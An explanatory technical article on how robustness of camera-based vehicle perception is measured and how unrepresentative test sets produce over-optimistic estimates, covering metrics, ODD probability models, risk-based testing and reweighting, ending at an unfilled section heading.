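# Representative Test Sets and Over-Optimistic Robustness Estimates for Camera-Based Vehicle Perception

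## What a robustness figure for camera perception measures

A camera-based perception system is a camera and the software that turns its images into a description of the road, including the position and class of each object. Cars with driver assistance use these systems to warn the driver or brake in an emergency. Automated vehicles use them for the whole driving task, usually together with radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Engineers call a perception system robust if it keeps working when light, weather, viewing angle or image quality change. A robustness figure measures how well it does so, for example as the share of test conditions it passes or the mildest fog in which it stops detecting cars.

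These figures now matter for ordinary cars too, because Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance protocol for 2026. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* reports proving-ground tests of a single camera and a long-range radar, run partly to find out whether current sensors can meet the new requirements.

### From an image to the brake

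When a car travels at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) towards a stationary car in its lane, its camera records images of the road ahead. An object detector, a neural network trained on labelled images, turns each image into a list of rectangles, each with a class such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then discards rectangles that score below a threshold, links the rest from image to image, and estimates distance and speed. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls the resulting list of objects the world model. The planner, the part of the software that decides on braking, uses this list rather than the image, so it cannot brake for the stationary car if the list omits it.

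The list also has to be right early enough. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calculate the stopping distance for a car that approaches a stop sign, and the same arithmetic holds for a stationary car:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

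Here $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, the car needs 25.84 metres to stop on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$). Rain both shortens the distance at which the detector finds the car ahead and lengthens the braking distance.

The detector can miss a car altogether (a false negative), so nothing triggers the brake. It can assign the wrong class, such as labelling a pedestrian as a stationary object, and the planner may then choose an unsuitable manoeuvre. It can place a car ten metres too far away. It can also get everything right, but only from 20 metres, when the vehicle needs 25.84 metres to stop. If it detects an object that isn't there (a false positive), the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. Vassilev and colleagues require the confidence, averaged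 over five detectors, to reach 0.75 before the vehicle comes within stopping distance and not to fall below that level afterwards. If it does, the planner might release the brake too early.

Testers decide partly by convention what counts as a failure. They judge whether a detection is correct by comparing its rectangle with a hand-drawn one and computing the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. Many benchmarks require an IoU of at least 0.5. A rectangle with an IoU of 0.49 then counts as both a missed car and a false detection, although a driver would call it a slightly misplaced car. Hoss and colleagues describe the line between existence errors and position errors as fuzzy.

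The confidence threshold is also a convention, and its meaning varies between detectors. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that are correct. In rain, the gap was 0.28 for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, and below 0.03 for three detectors of the widely used YOLO family. A threshold that suits clear weather can also be wrong in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a fixed detector finds fewer objects in bad weather, and examines whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover the missed objects.

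A small perception error can lead to a crash, though not every error does. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), one altered camera input led to a collision 96% of the way through the route, although the model's error on that input was low.

### Robustness, accuracy and attack

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an image or scene, such as added noise or fog, that a tester makes to probe robustness. A test value is the setting at which a test runs, such as a fog density, a sun angle or a target speed. Operating conditions are the conditions the system meets in use and how often each occurs. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer says the system should work. Operating conditions may differ from the ODD. For example, a motorway assistant with an ODD of daylight and dry roads may still be used on many drizzly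 evenings.

Robustness differs from accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy is usually measured by average precision, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector reports. The mean over all classes is mAP, and mAP50 is its value when a detection must have an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied 15 distortions, each at five severities, to the images of three standard datasets. On street scenes, Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 points on clean images to 12.2 on distorted ones. Newer detectors show the same pattern. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the accuracy of YOLOv9, v10 and v11 and of RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, declines steadily as synthetic distortions grow.

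Resistance to deliberate attack differs from robustness to natural conditions such as fog, because an attacker searches for a change that makes the network fail, and that change can be too small for a person to notice. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore proposes reporting performance by weather, light and severity separately from the success rate of attacks and the size of the change they need. The word "adversarial" does not reliably show which of the two a test measures, since Vassilev and colleagues use it both for a manipulated sticker on a stop sign and for a bush that happens to stand in front of one.

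### Four kinds of robustness figure

The simplest figure is the pass rate. The tester picks $N$ conditions, measures a quality $q_i$ in each (for instance the share of cars found), and counts how many reach a minimum:

$$R_{\text{pass}} = \frac{\text{number of conditions with } q_i \ge q_{\min}}{N}$$

This figure gives each condition equal weight, however often it occurs on the road, and counts a near miss the same as a total failure.

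A second kind divides performance under perturbation by performance on clean images. Michaelis and colleagues call it relative performance under corruption:

$$\text{rPC} = \frac{1}{P_{\text{clean}}}\cdot\frac{1}{N_c N_s}\sum_{c=1}^{N_c}\sum_{s=1}^{N_s} P_{c,s}$$

where $P_{c,s}$ is the accuracy under distortion $c$ at severity $s$. *RoboBEV* (2023) applied the same idea to systems that combine several cameras, and added a figure that divides a system's errors by those of a baseline model. The ratio looks fair because it gives every detector its own starting point, but that starting point can drive the result. In the 2019 experiments on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN with its smallest backbone (the part of the network that extracts image features) fell from 36.3 to 18.2 points, and with its largest from 41.3 to 23.4. Both lost about 18 points. Yet the ratio rose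 from 50% to 57%, simply because 18 points is a smaller share of a higher score.

The ratio of accuracy in bad conditions to accuracy in clear conditions can also favour the weaker detector. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime images only and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night. Faster R-CNN had the highest ratio, 0.804, against 0.747 for YOLO11m, but its accuracy in bad conditions was lower, at 0.450 against 0.509. Its ratio was higher because its accuracy in clear conditions was lower to begin with. The clear-weather scores also came from a different dataset than the bad-weather scores. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682), probably because the fog scenes were easier in some other respect. If so, the ratio is partly a comparison of two datasets.

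The third kind of figure asks how much perturbation the system tolerates. If $\delta$ is the strength of the perturbation,

$$\delta^{*} = \min\{\delta : \text{the system fails at } \delta\}$$

*Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines robustness at a single pixel as the smallest change to the image that alters the network's prediction for that pixel. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) defines it for a whole weather condition, using a coefficient based on the lowest intensity of bad weather at which the detector fails.

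The fourth figure is the greatest distance, in metres, at which the system reliably detects an object. It is the easiest of the four to compare with a stopping distance.

### The Perception Characteristics Distance

At long range, a detector's confidence fluctuates from one image to the next. The same car may get a confidence of 0.9 and then 0.3, so the greatest distance of detection has no obvious value. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, CVPR 2026) treats this fluctuation as part of the measurement.

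For each image they multiply the IoU of the detection by its confidence, which gives a score $y$ between 0 and 1. They fit a smooth curve to the average score as a function of distance. A statistical test then finds the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes markedly, and they compute a standard deviation for each stretch in between. On the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution around the curve, this yields, for every distance $x$, the probability that the score exceeds a chosen quality threshold. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the greatest distance at which that probability is still high enough:

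$$\text{PCD} = \max\{x : P(y_x > y_{\text{thres}}) > p_{\text{thres}}\}$$

With both thresholds at 0.5, for example, PCD is the farthest point at which the score is more likely than not to exceed 0.5. Because PCD depends on the two thresholds, aPCD averages it over many combinations of them.

For the experiment they drove a car with cameras along a test track in Virginia that can produce artificial rain, and photographed a red sedan and a pedestrian dummy at distances from 4 to 250 metres: 1,231 images in four conditions. They ran five published object detectors without any further training. For the sedan, Jiang and colleagues report these average distances, with the ordinary mAP50-style score (AP50) on the rainy night for comparison:

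| Detector | Clear day (m) | Rainy day (m) | Rainy night, streetlights (m) | Rainy night (m) | AP50, rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 0.133 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 34.3 | 29.6 | 0.297 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 32.2 | 23.8 | 0.212 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 37.1 | 21.5 | 0.362 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 34.3 | 37.3 | 0.288 |

The detectors with the longest and shortest ranges on a clear day swap places on a rainy night, so a buyer who tested only on clear days and chose the longest range would get the shortest range on a rainy night. The ranking also depends on the measure used. On the rainy night, GLIP ranks first by distance, but DyHead ranks first by average precision. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to GLIP's steadier scores and to the shorter stretch at long range in which it detects nothing. However, distance and conventional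 accuracy largely agreed in 11 of their 16 experiments.

The 37.3-metre average is not directly comparable with the 50.72 metres that a car needs to stop on a wet road at 30 mph, because it includes strict thresholds that no emergency brake would use (the team suggests values around 0.1 to 0.3 for emergency braking) and no one had adapted these detectors to the task. The score also rises with confidence, so a detector that gives low confidence to correct rectangles gets a short distance. Because PCD is defined as a maximum, a gap in detection at 40 metres does not shorten a PCD of 80 metres, although Vassilev and colleagues would count that gap as a safety concern.

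The data also come from only one sedan, one dummy and one track. The tests did not include a dry night, so they can't show how much of the collapse is due to darkness and how much to rain. The rain intensity is also uncertain, because the main text gives 64 mm per hour and the supplement gives 20 and 40. The reversal in the ranking is large enough that it probably does not depend on these details, but the individual distances in metres might.

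### One data set, two winners

An invented example shows how much the four figures can differ on the same data. Two detectors, A and B, are tested under five difficult conditions, and each is scored on the share of cars it finds. A detector passes a condition if it scores at least 0.60.

| Condition | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Fog, visibility 300 m | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Fog, visibility 150 m | 0.55 | 0.64 |
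| Fog, visibility 75 m | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Rain | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Night | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Greatest distance in rain with 9 of 10 detections | 80 m | 55 m |

The makers of A and B could each truthfully advertise the more robust product, depending on the measure they chose. A passes three of the five difficult conditions and B passes two, giving pass rates of 60% and 40%. A also does better on distance in rain. B retains more of its clear-day score under difficulty, averaging 0.59, or 84% of that score, while A averages 0.65, or 72% of its own. B also tolerates denser fog, first failing at 75 metres of visibility, compared with 150 metres for A.

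### Over-optimism, bias and chance

An over-optimistic estimate is a robustness figure better than the one the system would achieve under its operating conditions. Suppose A's maker leaves the two denser fogs out of the test. A passes the three remaining conditions, so the reported figure is 100%. If the car then drives on a coast where all five conditions are equally common, A's pass rate there is 60%, and the estimate is 40 percentage points too high. A test's representativeness is how closely its mix of conditions matches the mix in operation.

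For any figure where higher is better, the gap splits into two parts. Write $\hat{R}$ for the reported figure, $R_{\text{op}}$ for the figure under operating conditions, and $E[\hat{R}]$ for the average result if the tester repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh images:

$$\hat{R} - R_{\text{op}} = \underbrace{(E[\hat{R}] - R_{\text{op}})}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(\hat{R} - E[\hat{R}])}_{\text{chance error}}$$

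Bias comes from the test procedure. The missing fog shifts the figure in the same direction every time, and adding ten thousand more images of rain and light fog would not remove those 40 points. Chance error depends on which images happened to be in the test, and it can raise or lower the figure. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent images, so quadrupling that number about halves the error.

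Chance error can be large in bad weather because real images are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* mentions Foggy Driving, a test set of 101 images of real fog. A detector that passes 80 of them has a pass rate of 79%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 86%, even if all the images are independent. Chance error is larger still for rare objects. The night images that Mahin and colleagues used contain 22 trucks. Their YOLO detectors found 5 of these and Faster R-CNN found 9, but this difference may be due to chance, since the interval for 5 out of 22 is roughly 10% to 43% and 9 out of 22 is 41%. Because all four object classes count equally in the overall score, those 22 trucks determine a quarter of each detector's result at night.

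Publishing only the best of several results can turn chance error into bias. If a team tests ten versions of a detector on the same 101 images and publishes the best result, that result probably benefited from chance, and the published figure will on average be too high.

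## What it means for a test set to be representative

Detector A's pass rate was 40 points too high because its maker left the denser fogs out of the test. Engineers would call that test set unrepresentative, but they use "representative" for three separate properties. The first is coverage, the share of relevant conditions, or combinations of them, that the set contains at least once. The second is proportion, which means that conditions such as night make up the same share of the tests as they do of the driving. The third is having enough hard cases to show how the system fails. A test set can have any of these properties without the others, as three invented sets of 1,000 images show.

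| Condition | Share of driving | Checklist set | Random sample | Hard-case set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 60% | 997 | 600 | 0 |
| Dry night | 30% | 1 | 300 | 0 |
| Wet night | 9.9% | 1 | 100 | 500 |
| Low sun on a wet road | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 500 |

The checklist set has full coverage, yet it consists almost entirely of dry daylight. The random sample has nearly the right proportions but no low sun. Such gaps are common, since a random sample of a thousand images will miss a one-in-a-thousand condition about 37% of the time. An engineer could learn a lot about low sun from the hard-case set, but its overall pass rate is not a good estimate of the pass rate over a year of driving.

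Standards mostly use "representativeness" to refer to proportions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* that ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, defines it as a match between the distribution of the data and that of the environment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants both proportions and coverage, and calls coverage "completeness". Research has concentrated on coverage. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the methods for aircraft and road vehicles and found that most measure how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the data cover, not whether the data follow the right distribution.

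### Why coverage is not enough

A description of an ODD can cover the states a system encounters without reflecting how often each occurs. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) merge near-identical records before computing the ODD's boundary. They keep the number of visits to each state, but it doesn't affect the boundary's shape, so a state that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred ten thousand times. That is sensible for a boundary, but the boundary alone doesn't provide the frequencies needed to calculate an expected pass rate.

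Full coverage is also hard to reach. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, call completeness "theoretical" as long as there is no structured way from a list of conditions to actual test cases. Testers therefore often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every combination of two settings occurs at least once. Take three factors with two settings each: dry or rain, day or night, motorway or town. Four tests are enough:

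- dry, day, motorway
- dry, night, town
- rain, day, town
- rain, night, motorway

The test set includes every pair of conditions, but half of its tests take place in rain and half at night, regardless of how often it rains or how often people drive at night. It also has no test on a rainy night in town.

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tested how the choice of test images affects measured accuracy. They ran CenterNet, an object detector from 2019, on images from the COCO collection, chosen either at random or so that all combinations of two, three or four labels occurred. The stricter the combinatorial rule, the less the selected images resembled the whole collection, and none of the combinatorial sets reproduced the developer's figures. They also tested a network that classifies pedestrians by attributes such as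 age, with a stated accuracy of about 0.955. Selecting images evenly across the attributes gave a clearly different result. Selecting each attribute at its own frequency gave a result much closer to the stated accuracy, even when they had only estimated the frequencies from public statistics, and modelling the links between attributes brought it closer still.

Wiesbrock and Großmann drew the pedestrian test sets from the training data and compared their results with the developer's own figure, not with performance on a street. Their experiments therefore show only that two people testing the same network must use the same mix of test data to get the same result.

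### The bias from wrong proportions

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let $r_k$ be the pass rate in condition $k$, $q_k$ the condition's share of the test and $p_k$ its share of operation. The test measures $\sum q_k r_k$ on average, while the system achieves $\sum p_k r_k$ in use. The bias is the difference:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\, r_k$$

Suppose a system passes 99% of tests by day and 90% at night. The test set is 90% day and 10% night, but the cars do 60% of their driving by day and 40% at night.

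$$\text{tested: } 0.9 \times 99 + 0.1 \times 90 = 98.1\%$$

$$\text{in use: } 0.6 \times 99 + 0.4 \times 90 = 95.4\%$$

The estimated success rate is 2.7 percentage points too high. It implies 1.9 failures per hundred, but the rate on the road is 4.6, almost two and a half times as high.

With only two conditions, the bias is the error in the share multiplied by the gap between the pass rates, here $0.3 \times 9 = 2.7$ points. If the system performed equally well by day and at night, the wrong mix would not bias the estimate. Wrong proportions make the estimate over-optimistic only when easy conditions are over-represented. A test set split evenly between day and night gives 94.5%, which is 0.9 points too low.

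For any number of conditions there is a ceiling on the damage. The total variation distance (TVD) between two mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares,

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k|$$

and the bias can't exceed this distance multiplied by the gap between the best and the worst pass rate. In the day and night example the distance is 0.3 and the bias reaches the ceiling exactly.

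Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, makes the same point with a pet classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The maker has promised 90% accuracy overall. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while a colleague who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86% and rejects the product. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and at that ratio the classifier's accuracy is 90.7%. It therefore meets the promise, but neither tester could have known this without the ratio.

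Matching the share of each driving condition separately is not enough to make a test set representative, because the combinations of conditions must match too. For example, a car might do 40% of its driving at night, 20% on wet roads, and 12% on wet roads at night. Its system passes 99% of tests in all conditions except wet nights, where it passes 70%. A test set with 40% dry nights, 20% wet days and 40% dry days has the correct shares of night and wet driving but contains no wet nights, so the pass rate is 99% on the test set and 95.5% in use.

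Stefani and colleagues check proportions one parameter at a time, which leaves this gap open. They then check that pairs of settings occur, which would catch a total absence of wet nights, but a single wet-night image would satisfy that check.

Their yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the test mix $Q$ departs from the target mix $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

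Stefani and colleagues also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, but found it unsuitable for large data sets because, with enough data, even a trivial deviation becomes statistically significant. They rate a match excellent if it scores below 0.05, good from 0.05 to 0.15, poor from 0.30 to 0.50, and a fail above that. They describe these limits as engineering guidance, not regulation. With natural logarithms, the 90/10 test set scores 0.31 against the 60/40 target, which is rightly rated poor. The limits work less well for rare conditions. A test set that omits a condition making up 1% of driving scores about 0.08, with the small floor value they put into empty categories, so it counts as good and only the coverage check would find the omission.

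### A probabilistic model of the ODD

All these calculations require $p_k$, the operating mix, which testers are not given and must look for. Stefani and colleagues suggest looking first to recorded real-world data, then to reference simulations, then to a physically plausible assumption such as a normal distribution, and finally to expert judgement. If none of these is available, they flag the parameter as undefined.

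Collecting shares is manageable for single factors but not for every combination of them. Wiesbrock's report of September 2026 proposes a way around this problem, based on a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON). The ontology is a structured list of what can occur in the ODD, with the properties of each thing and the relations between them. The extension assigns a probability to every combination.

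1. The engineer lists the factors and divides each into classes, for example visibility into clear, dusty, very dusty and foggy. Each combination of classes is one abstract test case.
2. For each factor the engineer enters how often each class occurs, without regard to the other factors. Weather services and traffic statistics supply most of this. Sometimes a formula will do: wind speeds in Germany follow a known family of curves, the Weibull distributions, so a few parameters replace a table.
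3. The engineer then describes how the factors depend on each other. The description can be a rule (no snow when it is warm) or a curve (temperature rises towards midday and falls again), with a setting for how loosely reality follows it.
4. An algorithm computes the probability of every combination. It keeps each factor's own frequencies exactly as entered and, within that limit, stays as close as possible to the described dependencies.
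5. Software draws abstract test cases according to these probabilities and turns them into concrete ones. A "fast" vehicle with a range of 50 to 150 km/h might become one at 87 km/h, and a simulator then renders the scene.

For the temperature curve $F(t)$ over the time of day $t$, the algorithm looks for the joint distribution $\hat{p}$ with the smallest average distance between the temperature $T$ and the curve:

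$$\min_{\hat{p}} \sum_{t,T} |T - F(t)|\;\hat{p}(T,t)$$

This is an optimal transport problem, which standard solvers can handle. The approach is also easier to maintain than an ordinary table of conditional probabilities. If "rain" is split into light and heavy rain, the software recomputes every entry that depends on it, whereas in an ordinary table someone has to revise those entries by hand.

Wiesbrock uses a uniformity hypothesis to decide how finely to divide the factors. The engineer keeps dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. He concedes that hardly anyone can do this systematically, but the hypothesis still matters because the bias formula also relies on it when it treats $r_k$ as one number that is the same in the test and on the road. A neural network's failure rate may vary widely within a class that looks uniform to a person, such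 as "night".

The model then yields a criterion for ending the test. Let $p_0$ be the highest acceptable failure rate and $p$ the rate the tester expects, for which Wiesbrock suggests half of $p_0$. If $\alpha$ is the risk of rejecting a system that really fails at rate $p$, and $\beta$ the risk of accepting one that really fails at rate $p_0$, the test needs

$$n \ge \left(\frac{a\,s(p) + b\,s(p_0)}{p_0 - p}\right)^2, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{x(1-x)}$$

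cases. Here $a$ and $b$ are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result at failure rate $x$. Take $p_0$ = 1% and $p$ = 0.5%. With the customary choice of 5% for $\alpha$ and 20% for $\beta$, about 1,600 cases suffice. Custom is a poor guide here, however, because in this formula $\beta$ is the dangerous error, and a 20% chance of approving a system that fails twice as often as expected is hard to defend. Swapping the two values raises the number to about 2,000. At the level Wiesbrock mentions for detecting people on railway tracks, one miss in a million, the same formula gives some 20 million cases. He therefore pairs the method with simulation. The numbers also assume independent cases, and consecutive images from one drive are not independent.

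In a worked example from their 2024 paper, Wiesbrock and Großmann test a claimed failure rate of 5%, plus or minus half a percentage point, for a single class of conditions. They require 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures, and they accept a one-in-five chance of passing a false claim.

The railway example in the 2026 report covers track curvature, signals, weather and a few vehicles, many of them with placeholder frequencies. Wiesbrock leaves the comparison with conventional testing on a concrete system to future work, so there is no evidence yet that a pass rate from a PEON predicts the pass rate in service. The method does make the assumed mix explicit, so a customer or an auditor can dispute it.

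### Representativeness as an interval

A PEON gives one probability for each combination, even when there is little evidence for it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, by contrast, argue that because the true operating mix is unknown, any single number for the distance between test and operation hides how much of it is guesswork.

They begin with a prior guess $y_k$ for each condition's share and give it a strength $n_0$, as if it rested on $n_0$ imaginary observations. Then they add $n$ real observations from operation, of which $m_k$ fall into condition $k$. The updated estimate is a weighted average of the two:

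$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{n_0\, y_k + m_k}{n_0 + n}$$

The approach is "imprecise" because it computes the result for both the weakest and the strongest defensible $n_0$ and reports the range, instead of fixing one strength.

In an invented example, a manufacturer guesses that 20% of driving takes place at night and gives this prior a strength of 5 to 20 trips. It then logs 50 trips, 20 of them at night, which puts the estimated share of night driving between 34% and 38%. A test set with 10% night images is therefore 0.24 to 0.28 away from operation. If the system passes 99% of day images and 90% of night images, its pass rate is 98.1% on the test set and between 95.6% and 95.9% in use. The test result is too high at both ends of that range, so the manufacturer can correct it without first agreeing on the prior's strength.

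Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example with five factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), each with two settings, for a total of 32 combinations. They assume that 60% of driving is on motorways and 65% is in daytime, and that weather, speed and traffic depend on road type or time of day. Their invented test suite has 1,600 scenarios and deliberately includes too many difficult ones. They increase the weight of bad weather by a factor of 1.4, urban roads by 1.3 and night by 1.25, with smaller increases for heavy traffic and low speed. For prior strengths from 5 to 20, they report a total variation distance (TVD) between 0.00114 and 0.00452, and conclude that the suite is highly representative, with a mismatch below 0.5%.

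That conclusion is hard to accept. The weighting factors alone put the suite about 0.11 away from the mix assumed beforehand, more than twenty times the upper end of the reported interval. The reported distances also grow almost in proportion to the prior strength (0.0011 at 5, 0.0023 at 10, 0.0045 at 20). One would expect this pattern if the test suite's 1,600 scenarios were also used as the observations from operation, and the paper uses the same symbol for both sets of counts. The suite would then resemble operation because it is being compared largely with itself. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues come close to raising this problem when they list as future work the case in which both distributions come from the same data.

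The interval is also too narrow because it reflects only how much one trusts the prior and leaves out sampling error. Even with 1,600 independent observations of real driving, spread over 32 combinations, the observed mix would typically differ from the true mix by about 0.05.

None of this affects the method itself, which works as described when the observations come from the road. However, the comparison covers only conditions inside the ODD, a built-in limit that matters for driver assistance. It excludes the drizzly evenings when drivers use a motorway assistant designed for dry roads.

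### Testing most where harm is greatest

Both methods are meant to estimate an average over all driving, which can hide fatal failures. The table below again uses invented numbers and adds a column for harm, where a minor collision counts as 1.

| Area of the ODD | Share of driving | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 59% | 1% | 1 | 3% |
| Night, no pedestrian on an unlit road | 40% | 10% | 1 | 20% |
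| Night, pedestrian on an unlit road | 1% | 30% | 50 | 77% |

Cases with an unlit pedestrian account for 6% of the failures but more than three quarters of the harm. Leaving them out of the test set would raise the pass rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, so no check on the average would reveal the omission.

A risk-based test is therefore not proportional. In *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) start from the risk that society will accept and break it down into performance targets for the individual networks in the perception system. They split the ODD into small areas, called "μODDs", and distribute the testing effort over these according to risk, because they consider full coverage out of reach. How much coverage and statistical confidence an area needs depends on its safety integrity level, a grade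 engineers assign according to how much risk a function has to remove.

The idea of small areas with sharp borders comes from work on proving that a vehicle keeps safe distances. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) proposes one such area for flat, dry road and another that allows for patches of ice, so that a proof can assume definite conditions in each.

Harm needs its own column because the failure threshold does not predict it. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested driving models that go straight from images to a planned path, and measured this threshold, the strongest disturbance they tolerate, in different scenarios. Thresholds were equally high for stopping at a signal and passing another vehicle, but when the models failed, their errors were severe at signals and mild in passing.

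Averages can hide unfairness as well as danger. Wiesbrock describes a system that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people at a hundredth of the allowed rate and dark-skinned people at twice the allowed rate. With equal numbers of each, it just about meets the requirement overall but fails it for half the population. He proposes fixing one property, using the PEON's distribution for everything else, and applying the criterion for ending the test to that group alone. This is close to what Schleiß and colleagues want, which suggests that the two approaches conflict less than they appear to. A tester can use a probabilistic model to estimate how often each area occurs and still require a separate result for each.

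The drawback is the large number of areas. Ten factors with three settings each make 59,049, and ranking them by risk requires a failure rate for each area before anyone has tested it. The harm weights are also judgements. If the weight of 50 in the table were 10, the unlit pedestrian would account for 40% of the harm, and a tester who distributes effort by risk would plan a rather different test.

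### Oversampling rare cases and weighting them back

The obvious objection to a proportional test set is that it wastes effort on easy driving. If 1% of driving involves a pedestrian on an unlit road, only ten of 1,000 proportional tests would cover that case. If the system fails three of those ten, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 11% to 60%, which is too wide to support a safety decision. An engineer in the interview study *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) describes selecting more samples from night or snow when a model does badly in those conditions.

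The standard reply is that one can oversample the hard cases and correct for it afterwards. Run 300 of the 1,000 tests on the unlit pedestrian, and the interval for a 30% failure rate shrinks to roughly 25% to 35%. Then give each of those tests a weight of $p_k/q_k$, here 0.01/0.30 or one thirtieth, so that they count in the overall figure only as much as they do on the road. The result is the pass rate for operation,

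$$\hat{R} = \sum_k p_k\,\hat{r}_k$$

without the bias from the lopsided test. Wiesbrock recommends the same correction for test results that already exist, for instance from combinatorial testing.

Statistically the reply is sound, and for the day and night example one can work out what it costs. With 1,000 tests the corrected figure has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{p_k^2\, r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k}}$$

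where $n_k$ is the number of tests in condition $k$. A proportional set, with 40% of tests at night, has a standard error of 0.65 points. Moving two thirds of the tests to the night lowers it to 0.57. The original 90/10 set, once weighted back to 60/40, has 1.2 points, because each of its 100 night images now counts four times over. So weighting repairs the bias of a test set that neglects the night, but it can't supply the missing information.

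The two-thirds figure comes from Neyman allocation, a textbook rule that makes the number of tests in each condition proportional to $p_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$. Wiesbrock and Großmann also recommend the rule, but print it without the square root. Their version would put 86% of the tests at night and give exactly the same standard error as a proportional set.

In practice the correction depends on information that testers often lack. Each image needs a label for every condition in the model, and *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) found that existing datasets do not make all elements of an ODD equally accessible. Outside services can fill some of the gaps, but less accurately. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, intends its OpenODD format to let users quantify how often each attribute value occurs. This would help with $p_k$, though someone would still have to measure the frequencies.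 The correction also cannot account for a condition with no tests, because there is no pass rate to weight.

A subtler problem arises inside the categories. Suppose three quarters of the night images come from lit streets, where the system passes 95%, and a quarter from unlit roads, where it passes 75%. Together that makes the familiar 90%. If half of real night driving is on unlit roads, the true night figure is 85% and the overall figure 93.4%. Weighting by day and night still returns 95.4%, with nothing to show that it is wrong. The same happens when testers oversample night by picking the images that look difficult, except that the error then goes the other way. Images within a category have to be a random draw from that category. (Gaps between the tested values of a condition, such as fog at only one density, cause a related error, and weights can also attach to the causes of failures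 in place of categories like night.)

Oversampling also works only for conditions that somebody has thought of. Unlike a designed set, a random sample of real driving also contains the unlisted conditions, at their natural rate. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage metrics by De Gelder and colleagues, one of which measures how much of the recorded driving a catalogue of scenarios accounts for. This metric helps reveal gaps in the catalogue, because driving that fits no existing category is a candidate for a new one.

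This is a good reason to keep two test sets. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) recommends adding difficult samples on purpose to evaluate robustness, and collecting field test data at random. Heinzemann's talk for the supplier Bosch, *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, likewise concludes that perception needs several diverse test sets with specific purposes. The random set can then be used to check the designed one. If the weighted figure is 95.4% and a random sample of drives gives 93.4%, either the assumed mix is wrong or a category such as "night" contains differences that the weighting misses. With 1,000 independent tests in each set, a gap of two points is only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

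## Correlated images and overlap with training data

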